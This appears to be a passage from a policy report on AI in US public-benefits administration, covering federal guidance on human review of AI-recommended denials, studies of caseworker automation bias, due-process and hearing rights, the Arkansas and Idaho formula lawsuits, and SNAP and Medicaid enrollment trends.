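USDA says that if staff accept AI outputs without appropriate scrutiny, the agency "should stop using the AI" until it has redesigned the process and retrained the staff. HHS says only that agencies "may" stop. USDA's remedy is the strictest part of its advice on oversight, because it makes careless review a reason to withdraw the tool and not just to discipline the reviewer. Neither department says how much scrutiny is enough or how to measure it.

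The override rate, meaning how often reviewers reject the AI's recommendation, is the easiest figure to collect, but by itself it doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. If 5% of recommended denials are wrong, a perfect reviewer overturns exactly that 5%. A reviewer who overturns 5% at random has the same override rate but catches only about one in 20 of the wrong denials. To tell these reviewers apart, the agency has to know the right answer in at least some cases. It could mix in test cases with known errors, or have an experienced worker decide a sample of cases again without seeing the AI's recommendation.

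Both departments also say that human oversight is no substitute for fixing the root cause of bias or errors. In the 2023 Medicaid renewal fault, for example, correcting cases one at a time would have left the system producing the same mistake.

### What wrong advice does to caseworkers

The most relevant experiment on SNAP tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide cases. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave each caseworker 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The researchers made the questions hard by basing them on errors that federal quality reviews had found in state agencies' work.

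A control group of 31 people answered without a chatbot, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

The control group got 49% right. Caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots (53–73%) averaged 57%, and those with the most accurate (96–100%) averaged 76%. Chen, Esposito and colleagues put the average improvement at 40% in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a summary published by the chatbot's developer. That figure appears to express the trial's average gain of 21 percentage points as a share of the control group's score.

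The averages hide what happened when the chatbot was wrong. For 35 questions, the researchers could compare answers with a wrong suggestion, a correct one and none:

| Difficulty | Correct answers with a wrong suggestion | With no suggestion | With a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| Medium | 22% | 54% | 79% |
| Hard | 13% | 22% | 68% |
| All 35 questions | 19% | 38% | 73% |

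Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer on their own, though only four of the 35 questions were easy. Across all 35, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did slightly worse than if they had guessed.

Participants also could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or practically zero. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. Participants seemed to differ mainly in how willing they were to agree with the chatbot, and they did not agree less when it was less accurate.

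Gosciak and colleagues also found that caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65% on hard questions, because they rejected many of its suggestions. Reviewers of denials could similarly approve wrong denials or overturn correct ones.

The participants worked under worse conditions than a good agency would provide. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, the median answer took 37 seconds, and more than a third failed a check on whether they were reading carefully. State eligibility workers also have more SNAP training than the participants and can open the case file. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about careful review, but it is a reason to worry about review by someone who is short of time and sees only the recommendation.

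### Whether people trust software more than experts

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction about a person, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that contradicted it. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments.

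In the second experiment, the 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether the advice came from software or an expert. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and did not find that pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

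These results count against the idea that officials defer to software more than to human experts. They are less reassuring about human review, because officials may still trust both too much.

### When staff caught the errors

The best evidence that staff can catch errors comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. The software labeled investigation mandatory for the highest-risk cases, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip one.

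A technical fault then caused the software to miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their judgment. More than half of the underscored cases they sent led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others they sent.

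They were worse at rejecting false alarms. They sent for investigation 66% of all cases the software labeled mandatory, and 57% of the cases it labeled mandatory by mistake. The gap suggests some discernment, but they still sent most of the mislabeled cases. A wrong recommendation to deny benefits is more like a false alarm than a missed risk, so this weaker result is the more relevant one for benefits.

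De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why workers caught as many errors as they did, but they suggest several reasons: workers heard the call itself, could open the county's records, which still held the correct information, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. USDA advises training staff to work without such tools, and this training becomes more important as experienced staff leave.

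A newer study at a Colorado benefits agency, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment insurance claimants and their former employers. Eight adjudicators worked through past claims, alternating weekly between using the tool and working alone. Members of the agency's quality team then compared the 788 drafts without knowing which ones were written with the tool.

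Adjudicators using the tool sent the AI's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and the quality team preferred the adjudicators' edited versions to the AI's originals. Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. But the tool saved an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance, and it did not improve average quality.

Drafting questions is easier to supervise than approving denials, because an adjudicator has to read a draft to edit it but can approve a denial with one click. The sample was small, and managers helped choose the participants.

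The most useful comparison for designing review may be one that involved no AI. The quality team preferred questions that adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to those the agency had originally sent, 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or more careful because they were being studied. They also had no backlog to clear. If the lack of a backlog explains even part of the gap, giving staff more time could improve their work more than this tool did.

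People may try harder in a study, and the same problem may arise when an agency observes real work, as the departments advise. Reviewers who know a manager is watching may open documents they would normally skip, so the agency should also check computer logs or use unannounced test cases.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. The policies also do harm by giving officials and the public false confidence in a flawed system, which lets an agency adopt a tool it could not have justified without the promise of review. When the tool causes harm, the agency and its vendor can blame the worker who approved the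 decision.

Green would make the institution, rather than the individual reviewer, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight. The agency could go ahead only if its case passed a democratic public review.

The Allegheny study is the strongest evidence against Green's first claim. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that full automation is risky and that staff should be free to contradict the software. But the Allegheny workers had information that did not come from the tool. Reviewers in Tennessee's Medicaid program often had only an incomplete screen to work from, and errors got through in those cases. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Green's, that people can catch errors when they have independent evidence and know how to use it.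 Many agencies provide neither the evidence nor the knowledge to use it.

Green's concern about legitimacy holds even if reviewers catch some errors. An agency can truthfully say that a person checks every denial without knowing whether the checks find anything. HHS and USDA avoid part of this problem because, under their guidance, a caseworker's review does not move an eligibility tool to a lower risk tier. But they do not ask states to show before launch that reviewers can catch the tool's errors.

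FNS's approval process for AI in SNAP comes closest to Green's first stage, because a state must explain how it will monitor accuracy and audit individual actions. The state does not have to present evidence about its reviewers, and the public has no vote.

Green's proposal would slow the adoption of useful tools as well as harmful ones. It would also be hard for a small agency to carry out. Colorado's trial took adjudicators and quality staff away from a backlog of cases, even though the state had university researchers and the Department of Labor as partners. A reasonable compromise would be to require evidence about reviewers only for tools that recommend denials or cuts, and to let states share results when they use the same product in the same way.

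### Designing the reviewer's job

In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) turn the general conditions into design choices. They wrote the report for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a project that supports people challenging harmful benefits technology. They acknowledge that little research exists on what oversight should look like in practice, and that nobody yet knows what training reviewers need.

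One of their suggestions is to experiment with when staff see the AI's advice. They cite research by Ujué Agudo and colleagues in which wrong advice swayed people less if they had already made their own judgment. This order also takes the most time, because the worker has to decide the case before seeing the software's recommendation. An agency could limit the extra time by using this order only when the AI recommends denying or cutting benefits, but it would have to hide that from reviewers, who could otherwise infer the AI's answer from being given the case.

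They also want reviewers to see the original data as well as the AI's interpretation of it. For a SNAP denial based on income, the reviewer would see the pay stub beside the figure the software extracted. The Allegheny workers had this kind of access.

It is less clear that citations help. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that quoting the policy manual might help caseworkers verify a chatbot's answer. But in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, citations increased trust in both good and bad advice. When an AI answer came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one. Physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. The questions with and without supporting citations may have differed in other ways, but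 a benefits agency still should not assume that a link to the manual makes staff more careful, particularly if they have no time to open it.

How an agency manages its reviewers matters as much as what the screen shows them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies not to reward speed, and to increase staff time as the number of AI decisions grows. They also recommend recording when and how staff override the AI, and investigating if the override rate suddenly drops. A drop could mean that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking, so the agency would need to examine cases to find out.

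If reviewers keep correcting the same error, such as too few home-care hours for people with cerebral palsy, senior staff should fix the system instead of relying on reviewers to catch it. The report also suggests presuming a decision in the person's favor when a shortage of reviewers delays it. That would be easiest for people already enrolled, whose benefits could continue. A new SNAP applicant would still need a merit worker to certify the household.

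### Illustration: reviewing 1,000 recommended denials

Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 denials, and 50 of them are wrong. A caseworker's time costs \$40 an hour, or roughly \$80,000 a year in salary and overhead. These figures and the catch rates below are invented to show how the quantities relate.

At five minutes each, reviewing all 1,000 cases takes 83 hours and costs about \$3,300. At 20 minutes each, it takes 333 hours and costs about \$13,300.

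| Share of wrong denials caught | Caught | Remaining | Cost per error caught, 5-minute review | Cost per error caught, 20-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 40 | \$333 | \$1,333 |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | \$111 | \$444 |
| 90% | 45 | 5 | \$74 | \$296 |

An agency cannot simply choose the review that looks like the best value, one that takes five minutes and has a 90% catch rate. Checking documents takes time, so short reviews probably catch fewer errors. If 15 more minutes per case raised the catch rate from 20% to 60%, the agency would spend another \$10,000 and prevent 20 more wrong denials, at \$500 each. That equals one month's benefit for a household entitled to \$500 a month in SNAP. If the extra time raised the catch rate only to 30%, each additional error caught would cost \$2,000.

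The experiments do not establish which row is realistic. In the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion answered correctly 19% of the time, which resembles the top row, but they worked quickly and without documents. The Allegheny workers declined to investigate 43% of the cases that the software had mistakenly labeled mandatory, but they also declined to investigate 34% of all cases labeled mandatory, so the 43% is not a catch rate either.

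The same numbers show why the departments want agencies to fix root causes. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong denials come from one fault, such as software that misreads a common type of pay stub. Fixing that fault leaves 20 wrong denials before anyone reviews a case. If reviewers then catch 60% of those, eight remain, compared with 20 if the agency relies on review alone.

Reviewers also make mistakes in the other direction. If they overturn 2% of the 950 correct denials, 19 ineligible households receive benefits.

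To replace the invented figures with real ones, an agency would have to measure:

- the share of recommended denials that are wrong
- the share of those errors that reviewers catch
- the share of correct recommendations that reviewers overturn
- the time reviewers actually spend on each case
- the benefits that households lose when a wrong denial gets through

The catch rate is the hardest to measure because wrong denials are a small share of the total. If 5% are wrong, a random sample of 200 cases contains about ten errors, too few for a reliable estimate. Finding 100 errors would mean deciding about 2,000 cases again, which would take about 667 hours at 20 minutes each. Test cases with planted errors take less time, but the errors have to resemble those the system really makes.

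Federal quality control already requires states to check samples of denied and closed SNAP cases. Magesh and colleagues cite a federal figure that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. That measure also counts procedural faults, such as a defective notice, so it does not mean that 44% of the denied households were eligible. If a state also recorded which of the sampled cases involved an AI recommendation, and what the reviewer did with it, the state could begin estimating its own error and catch rates.

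## Notice, appeal to a person and checking how a decision was made

When reviewers miss a wrong denial, the household can still appeal. This right predates the software and applies whether a caseworker, a bot or an AI system made the decision. To use it, the household has to know why it lost benefits, and the official hearing the appeal has to be able to check whether the reason was sound.

### What *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires

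The constitutional basis is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents on cash assistance had sued because officials were ending their payments without a hearing. The city responded with a procedure that had several stages of human review. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first discussed it with the recipient. If the caseworker then recommended ending aid, a supervisor had to agree. If the recipient objected within seven days, a higher official reviewed the record and any written statement. Payments stopped if that official agreed, and the recipient could get a full hearing only afterward.

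The Court held that this was not enough. Three officials might look at a case, but the recipient could not speak to the one who made the final decision or question the evidence. Welfare is a legal entitlement for people who qualify, the Court reasoned, so the Due Process Clause applies. Someone who loses it by mistake may have nothing to live on while the dispute continues. A state must therefore offer a hearing before it ends payments, with:

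- timely notice that details the reasons
- a chance to present evidence in person and to question adverse witnesses
- permission to bring a lawyer, though the state need not provide one
- a decision that rests only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and gives reasons
- an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the original decision

The Court also repeated an older principle, relevant to software, that "the evidence used to prove the Government's case must be disclosed" so that the person can show it is untrue.

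Justice Hugo Black dissented, partly because the government would have to keep paying people it believed were ineligible and could rarely recover the money. The majority accepted that cost. *Goldberg* concerned people already receiving aid. New applicants for SNAP and Medicaid can also get a hearing under program rules, but they have no benefits to keep while they wait.

### Hearing rights in SNAP and Medicaid

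SNAP's notice rule is *7 CFR § 273.13* (2025), and its hearing rule is *7 CFR § 273.15* (2025). For Medicaid, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries* names *Goldberg* and requires state hearing systems to meet its standards.

| Subject | SNAP | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a cut | Usually at least 10 days | Usually at least 10 days, or 5 for probable fraud |
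| Content of the notice | The reason, in easily understandable language | The specific reasons and the regulations behind them |
| Time to request a hearing | 90 days | Up to 90 days, as the state sets |
| When benefits continue | The household appeals within the notice period and its certification has not expired | The enrollee appeals before the cut takes effect |
| Time to decide | 60 days for a state-level hearing | Ordinarily 90 days, less in urgent cases |
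| Hearing official | No personal stake or direct role in the decision, and not the worker's immediate supervisor | Impartial, with no direct role in the decision |

A SNAP household can request a hearing by telling the agency that it wants to appeal. The agency must help if asked and provide the relevant case materials free of charge. In Medicaid, a person can also request a hearing because the state has not acted on a claim promptly. An applicant whose case is at the bottom of an automated queue can therefore appeal the delay, even without a denial.

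Continuing benefits during an appeal gives households limited protection. In SNAP, continued benefits stop when the certification period ends, even if the hearing is still pending, so they do little for a household that the state turns down at renewal. A household that loses its hearing must also repay the disputed benefits. If it kept \$500 a month for two months, it owes \$1,000. A family that is unsure of its case may reasonably decline continued benefits.

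States also make mistakes in applying the rule. Three people in Arkansas's home-care program asked to keep their services until their hearings, but the state cut them off, two of them for about three months. The state said this was an error. A federal appeals court allowed their due process suit to proceed (*Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie*, Justia, 2022).

In 2025, however, the same court ruled against Gillian Filyaw, a Nebraska woman who argued that the notice ending her Medicaid coverage was inadequate. It held that she had not alleged an ongoing violation, so the state's immunity barred her claim, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. She asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. Under that ruling, a federal court may be unable to restore coverage that a person has already lost after a defective notice, so the state's own hearing matters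 more.

### What the 2024 guidance adds

Program law requires a state to explain its decision, but not to mention that software helped make it. Under the USDA framework, a public-facing AI system should carry a prominent notice and a plain-language description of how the AI contributes to outcomes. For AI that the public does not use directly, USDA recommends a notice in program materials, such as the application form or the website. A household could therefore learn that the state uses AI but not whether AI affected its own case.

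Under the advice on explanations, when AI influences an adverse action, the state must explain why the system produced that result in that instance, give the principal reasons accurately and simply, and tell the person how to fix the problem or appeal. Suppose a scanner misreads monthly wages of \$1,250 as \$7,250. "Your income is too high" gives the family a reason but not enough information to find the error. Adding "We counted \$7,250 from your March pay stub" would let them find it quickly. Tennessee's notices in *A.M.C. v. Smith* had a more basic problem, which was that they cited a long set of regulations instead of the rule behind the decision.

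USDA also advises states to have a person consider an appeal first, without requiring the household to opt out of an automated process. HHS lists access to information about a system's inputs and workings as a due process concern.

### Who can opt out of AI

USDA recommends a human alternative to public-facing AI wherever practicable. The alternative should be easy to find and not involve a disproportionately long wait. For example, callers during business hours should be able to leave a virtual agent and speak to a person. After hours, the alternative can be a multilingual phone menu that does not use AI. HHS gives the same examples but says only that callers "could" have these choices.

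USDA does not call for an opt-out from back-office processes, tools for employees, document scanning, or AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. An applicant can therefore refuse to talk to a chatbot but not to be scored for fraud, even though the fraud score is more likely to lead to her losing benefits.

The exceptions have practical reasons. People committing fraud would opt out of fraud detection, and a separate paper process for everyone who dislikes scanners would be expensive. But the exceptions leave explanations and appeals as the main protection against uses that applicants can't see.

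### Keeping a record of one decision

The USDA framework quotes Executive Order 14110's instruction on auditing the logic of individual decisions but does not explain how to carry it out. It tells states to keep logs and system records for evaluating the system as a whole, mainly for bias. For SNAP, the audit requirement in FNS's approval process comes closer to the order's instruction.

To reconstruct a decision, a state would need at least the data as the system read them, the version of the software used at the time, its output, and any change a worker made. The current version may give a different answer from the earlier one. An original document, such as a pay stub, isn't enough because the scanner may have misread it.

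USDA also advises states to delete data as soon as possible and not to keep it longer just to use AI. This is sensible for privacy, but a state that deletes data too soon could erase the evidence before a household appeals. A workable minimum would be to keep the record of each adverse decision until the 90 days for requesting a hearing have passed and any appeal is over.

When an audit finds a fault, USDA recommends that staff be able to switch off the AI function quickly without new programming, and that they know how to do the work without it. States should also look for patterns in AI-informed decisions that people overturn on appeal.

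### Arkansas's formula for home-care hours

Arkansas's ARChoices program pays for help with bathing, dressing and meals for about 8,000 elderly or disabled people on Medicaid. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of help to award. In January 2016 the state began using a formula instead. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, CMS had approved the program on the understanding that the state would adopt an objective tool.

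The formula worked in three steps:

1. An assessor asked set questions, such as whether the person needed help with eating or using the bathroom.
2. Software used the answers and the person's diagnoses to assign a "resource utilization group".
3. The group determined the hours of care.

Most people were limited to fewer than 40 hours a week, with more for those who met special criteria, such as being on a breathing machine (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018)). The two earlier programs had maximums of about 48 and 56 hours (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*).

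Because the hours depended on the group, an answer that moved someone to a different group could change their hours sharply. Needs that no question covered had no effect on the result. The nurse could see the answers and the hours but not how the answers determined the hours. She also no longer had discretion to add hours for a person who plainly needed them.

Seven recipients sued in January 2017 and alleged that the switch had reduced their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size would leave someone who had received 56 hours a week with about 32.

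The Markup (2020) reported that, during the lawsuit, advocates found the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, an error that lowered the hours of hundreds of people. A recipient appealing alone could hardly have discovered this, because her diagnosis and answers might be correct and she would have no way to compare her result with those of others with the same condition.

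In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule authorizing it, because the state's public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. The ruling was not based on the formula's accuracy and did not require a nurse to set the hours.

The order had a large but temporary effect. The state issued an emergency rule, and Griffen held the state in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The trial court lifted the injunction after the state properly adopted a new rule, and the Supreme Court then dismissed the state's main appeal as moot. Better public notice may have let nurses and patients spot problems early, but the order did not guarantee that a new formula would be right.

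### Idaho's secret formula

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a formula that set their budgets for home and community care. IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* reports that a new version, introduced around 2011, cut some budgets by as much as 42%. When people asked how the state had calculated their budgets, it refused to disclose the formula and called it a trade secret, even though the state had built the formula itself and had no vendor to protect.

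The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012. The case revealed that the state had started with deeply flawed data, discarded most of it, and built the formula on the rest. The court found that participants received no explanation and had no written standards to consult. In 2016 it ruled that the formula violated due process, and Idaho agreed to improve it.

DREDF's *How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled Peoples Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021) identifies three main arguments against automated benefits systems: a lack of due process, a failure to hold public rulemaking, and cuts so deep that they push people into institutions, in violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Arkansas ruling rested on the rulemaking argument and the Idaho ruling on due process. The due process argument helps a person with an appeal more, because a state can publish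 a rule about a formula and still leave her unable to check how it was used in her case.

### What a hearing officer can correct

Idaho had appeals heard by human officials, but according to Richard Eppink, the ACLU's legal director there, they considered it "beyond my authority and my expertise to question the quality of this result". The officials were independent of the original decision, as *Goldberg* requires, but could not examine the basis for it.

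How much an officer can do depends on where the error is. A wrong fact is the easiest to correct, because the officer can check it against the evidence, such as by comparing a scanned wage with the pay stub. Faulty code is harder to correct, but the officer can still catch the error by applying the written rule by hand. In the mid-2000s, coders put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, and some pregnant women were denied Medicaid. An officer who looked up the written rule could have seen that the denial was wrong.

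In Arkansas and Idaho, the formula set the hours or the budget. The officer had no separate standard that gave the right number, so checking the inputs would only confirm that the formula had run. To check whether the number was right, the officer would have needed the formula, the data behind it, and probably an expert. A machine-learning model is just as hard to check, even when no one is hiding it, because it has no written rule to compare with the regulation.

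Existing hearing rules give appellants some leverage. SNAP officials may not let records affect their decision if the household has no opportunity to challenge them. On a plain reading, a state that refuses to reveal how a vendor's fraud score works can't rely on the score at the hearing and has to prove its case with other evidence. In Medicaid, *Procedures*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the hearing officer access to the agency information needed for a proper decision. A state can provide this information only if it has it, so HHS advises states to require sufficient access to the system in their vendor contracts.

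Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who works on such assessment systems, disagrees that people need to understand them. He told IHPI's source that his washing machine isn't simple either, and that a complex formula can distribute limited care more fairly. He has a point about complexity, since nurses' judgment wasn't transparent either. But while anyone can see whether a washing machine has cleaned the clothes, a disabled man can't tell whether 32 hours is correct or a coding error unless someone shows him how his answers led to it. Fries does recommend letting people adjust the results and phasing in changes, and said Arkansas had ignored his advice.

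To challenge an AI-assisted decision, an appellant needs to know which facts the system used, which of them mattered most, and what would have changed the outcome. She doesn't need the source code. The officer hearing the appeal needs the same information and the authority to depart from the system's result.

### What appeal rates reveal about errors

There appear to be no national figures on how often people appeal SNAP or Medicaid decisions involving AI, or how often they win. Even accurate figures would be a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong.

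Consider two invented systems that each deny 1,000 people. Assume that every hearing reaches the correct result.

| | Clear notices | Vague notices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 50 | 200 |
| Wrongly denied people who appeal | 10 | 10 |
| Correctly denied people who appeal | 10 | 10 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong denials that remain | 40 | 190 |

Both systems have a 2% appeal rate and a 50% success rate, but one makes four times as many errors. Its notices are so unhelpful that only 5% of the people it wrongly denies appeal, compared with 20% in the other system. An agency that looked only at appeals would think the two were equally accurate.

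The opposite mistake is to treat the success rate of appeals as the error rate of all denials. Half the appeals succeed in both systems, but only 5% of denials are wrong in one and 20% in the other. ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No* cautions against reading the 90% error rate attributed to nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care patients need after leaving the hospital, in a similar way. That figure counts only decisions that people appealed.

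The best evidence that an unappealed decision can be wrong comes from Michigan's unemployment agency, which reversed most of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Some people never saw the notice, and others may have doubted that they could win. The Supreme Court had noted this problem in *Goldberg*, quoting a law review article's point that an appeal takes security, awareness and tenacity that "few dependent people have".

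Appeals are more useful for finding particular faults than for estimating the overall error rate. If ten successful appeals in one month involve the same type of pay stub, the agency should check every case with that type of stub, including those nobody appealed. To estimate the overall rate, it has to re-examine a random sample of denials.

### Review before a decision and after it

A review before benefits are denied covers everyone facing a denial, including people who would never appeal, and the agency has to wait instead of the household. A caseworker's twenty-minute review can prevent a SNAP dispute that might otherwise take up to 60 days. But a reviewer usually sees only what is already in the file. At a hearing, the person affected can explain that she left a job in April or that the wages belong to someone with the same name. The New York officials in *Goldberg* reviewed cases carefully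 on paper, but the Court still required them to hear the recipient.

Review before a denial and appeals after it correct more errors together than either does alone. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 recommended denials were wrong. If one in five wrongly denied people appeals and wins, appeals alone correct ten errors and leave 40. If reviewers first catch 60% of the errors, 20 wrong denials remain, and appeals at the same rate correct four of those, leaving 16 households without benefits they should have.

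Continuing benefits during an appeal makes the distinction less clear, because someone who appeals in time gets a hearing before losing any benefits. New applicants and SNAP households whose certification has run out don't have this option. If an agency can carefully review only some of its recommended denials, it should start with the ones for these two groups.

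## Using AI to help eligible people enroll and stay enrolled

Reviewers and hearing officers can help only people who have applied. Many eligible people never apply, and others don't get or keep benefits because they miss a step in an application or renewal. States, nonprofits and companies are trying AI tools that find these people, remind them of deadlines and guide them through the forms. But the strongest evidence of higher enrollment comes from experiments that offered people information, phone help or flexible interviews, and none of these tested AI. The best-documented AI evaluations measured whether the tools' answers were correct, not whether more people got benefits.

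### How many eligible people miss out

A program's participation rate is the share of eligible people who are enrolled:

$$\text{participation rate} = \frac{\text{eligible people enrolled}}{\text{all eligible people}}$$

States can count the people they have enrolled, but researchers have to estimate how many qualify because nobody keeps a list of eligible people who have not applied.

USDA estimated that 88% of eligible people participated in SNAP in fiscal year 2022, the highest rate in nearly 50 years of estimates and apparently the latest available. USDA's *National and State-Level Estimates of WIC Eligibility and Program Reach in 2023* shows a much lower rate for WIC, the department's nutrition program for pregnant women, new mothers and children under five.

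| Program and group | Period | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP, all eligible people | Fiscal year 2022 | 88% |
| SNAP, people aged 60 and over | Fiscal year 2022 | 55% |
| SNAP, households above the poverty line | Fiscal year 2022 | About half |
| WIC, all eligible people | 2023 | 56.1% |
| WIC, infants | 2023 | 82.3% |
| WIC, four-year-olds | 2023 | 26.9% |

Eligible people who are not enrolled in SNAP are mostly older people and those in households just above the poverty line, since nearly all eligible households below the line were enrolled, according to USDA. In WIC, families drop out as their children grow. Nearly 5.2 million eligible people were not enrolled in WIC in 2023, the latest year for which figures were available in June 2026 (FRAC, 2026).

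For Medicaid, the available figures count people who are eligible for coverage but uninsured. *A Closer Look at the Remaining Uninsured Population Eligible for Medicaid* (Drake, Rudowitz and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 6.4 million of the 25.6 million uninsured people under 65 were eligible for Medicaid in 2022, before states resumed ending people's coverage in 2023. *Key Facts about the Uninsured Population* (Tolbert, Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 13.9 million uninsured people, just over half of the total, were eligible for either Medicaid or subsidized private insurance in 2024.

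Cost was the most common reason uninsured adults gave for lacking coverage, at 61.7%, while 28.0% said they did not need or want it and 21.0% cited difficulty signing up. The respondents include people who do not qualify for help, but some of those who cited cost may have been eligible for Medicaid and assumed that all insurance was too expensive.

### What the one-in-three finding measures

In *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden, and Procedural Denials*, Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East (2026) found that about one in three SNAP applicants in one state receives a procedural denial. They used about a decade of administrative records from the state, which they identify only as "a mountain-plains state", so the figure is not a national rate.

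According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research group that opposes cuts to SNAP, the state denied nearly two in three new applications. It denied 35% of all new applications for procedural reasons, almost as many as it approved. At renewal, it denied two in five households. More than 80% of those denials were procedural, which comes to 32% of all renewals.

Some households denied for procedural reasons may have been ineligible, since someone who finds a job may not bother to finish the paperwork. But people with no earnings had equally high rates of procedural denial at renewal, and most of them probably still qualified.

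Cook and colleagues also tested whether work requirements add to the problem. They used the exemption for people aged 50 and over and compared periods when the requirement applied with periods when the government waived it. The overall denial rate was 65% with the requirement and 60% without it, and procedural denials accounted for the entire difference. H.R. 1 has since extended work requirements to more SNAP recipients, so procedural denials may become more common.

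### Why SNAP enrollment is falling

SNAP enrollment fell by more than 13% in 12 months, far faster than the government had estimated, according to PBS News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026). The decline has continued, with 35.9 million participants by August 2026, 5.7 million fewer than in July 2025 and the lowest number in 17 years, according to CBPP's analysis, reported in Blake's *SNAP tracker map shows states where most people lost food assistance* (2026).

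These counts don't show why people left, as EconoTimes' *U.S. SNAP Participation Drops 5.5 Million From July 2025 to July 2026* (2026) points out. Suppose 100 people are eligible and 88 are enrolled. If a new law makes ten of the 88 ineligible, 78 of the remaining 90 eligible people are enrolled, and the participation rate falls only from 88% to 87%. If ten people instead lose benefits because of missed forms, they are still eligible, so 78 of 100 are enrolled and the rate falls to 78%. Enrollment falls by ten in both cases, but better help with applications could prevent only the second loss.

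CBPP's *SNAP Tracker* makes a good case that falling need is not the cause of the drop in SNAP participation, because unemployment has stayed at about 4% since July 2025. But this evidence does not distinguish people who lost eligibility from people who still qualify.

Arizona probably has many of both. More than 400,000 people there, nearly 47% of participants, had lost SNAP by the time ProPublica investigated. State officials attributed the drop to policy changes that H.R. 1 required. ProPublica found that the state had denied eligible people and that applicants could not get interviews. The agency had laid off about 500 employees, including roughly 160 eligibility specialists, and was trying to lower its payment error rate to avoid federal penalties. Charisma Garcia, a mother of two, called for weeks and reached only a recording. She then lined up at an office before sunrise, where a guard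 told her there were no in-person interviews.

An outreach message would not have helped Garcia, because she already knew about SNAP and wanted to apply. It could have made her wait longer by bringing in more applicants. Suppose an office can complete 1,000 interviews a week and receives 950 applications. If outreach raises applications by 10%, to 1,045, the backlog grows by 45 every week. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), which models access to SNAP as a queue, treats AI as a possible way to shorten the time each case takes or let people serve themselves. In a state like Arizona, either change may matter more than finding new applicants.

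### Finding eligible people and contacting them

In data matching, software compares enrollment records from two or more programs, often without using AI. It lists people who are in one program and appear to qualify for another so that the agency can contact them.

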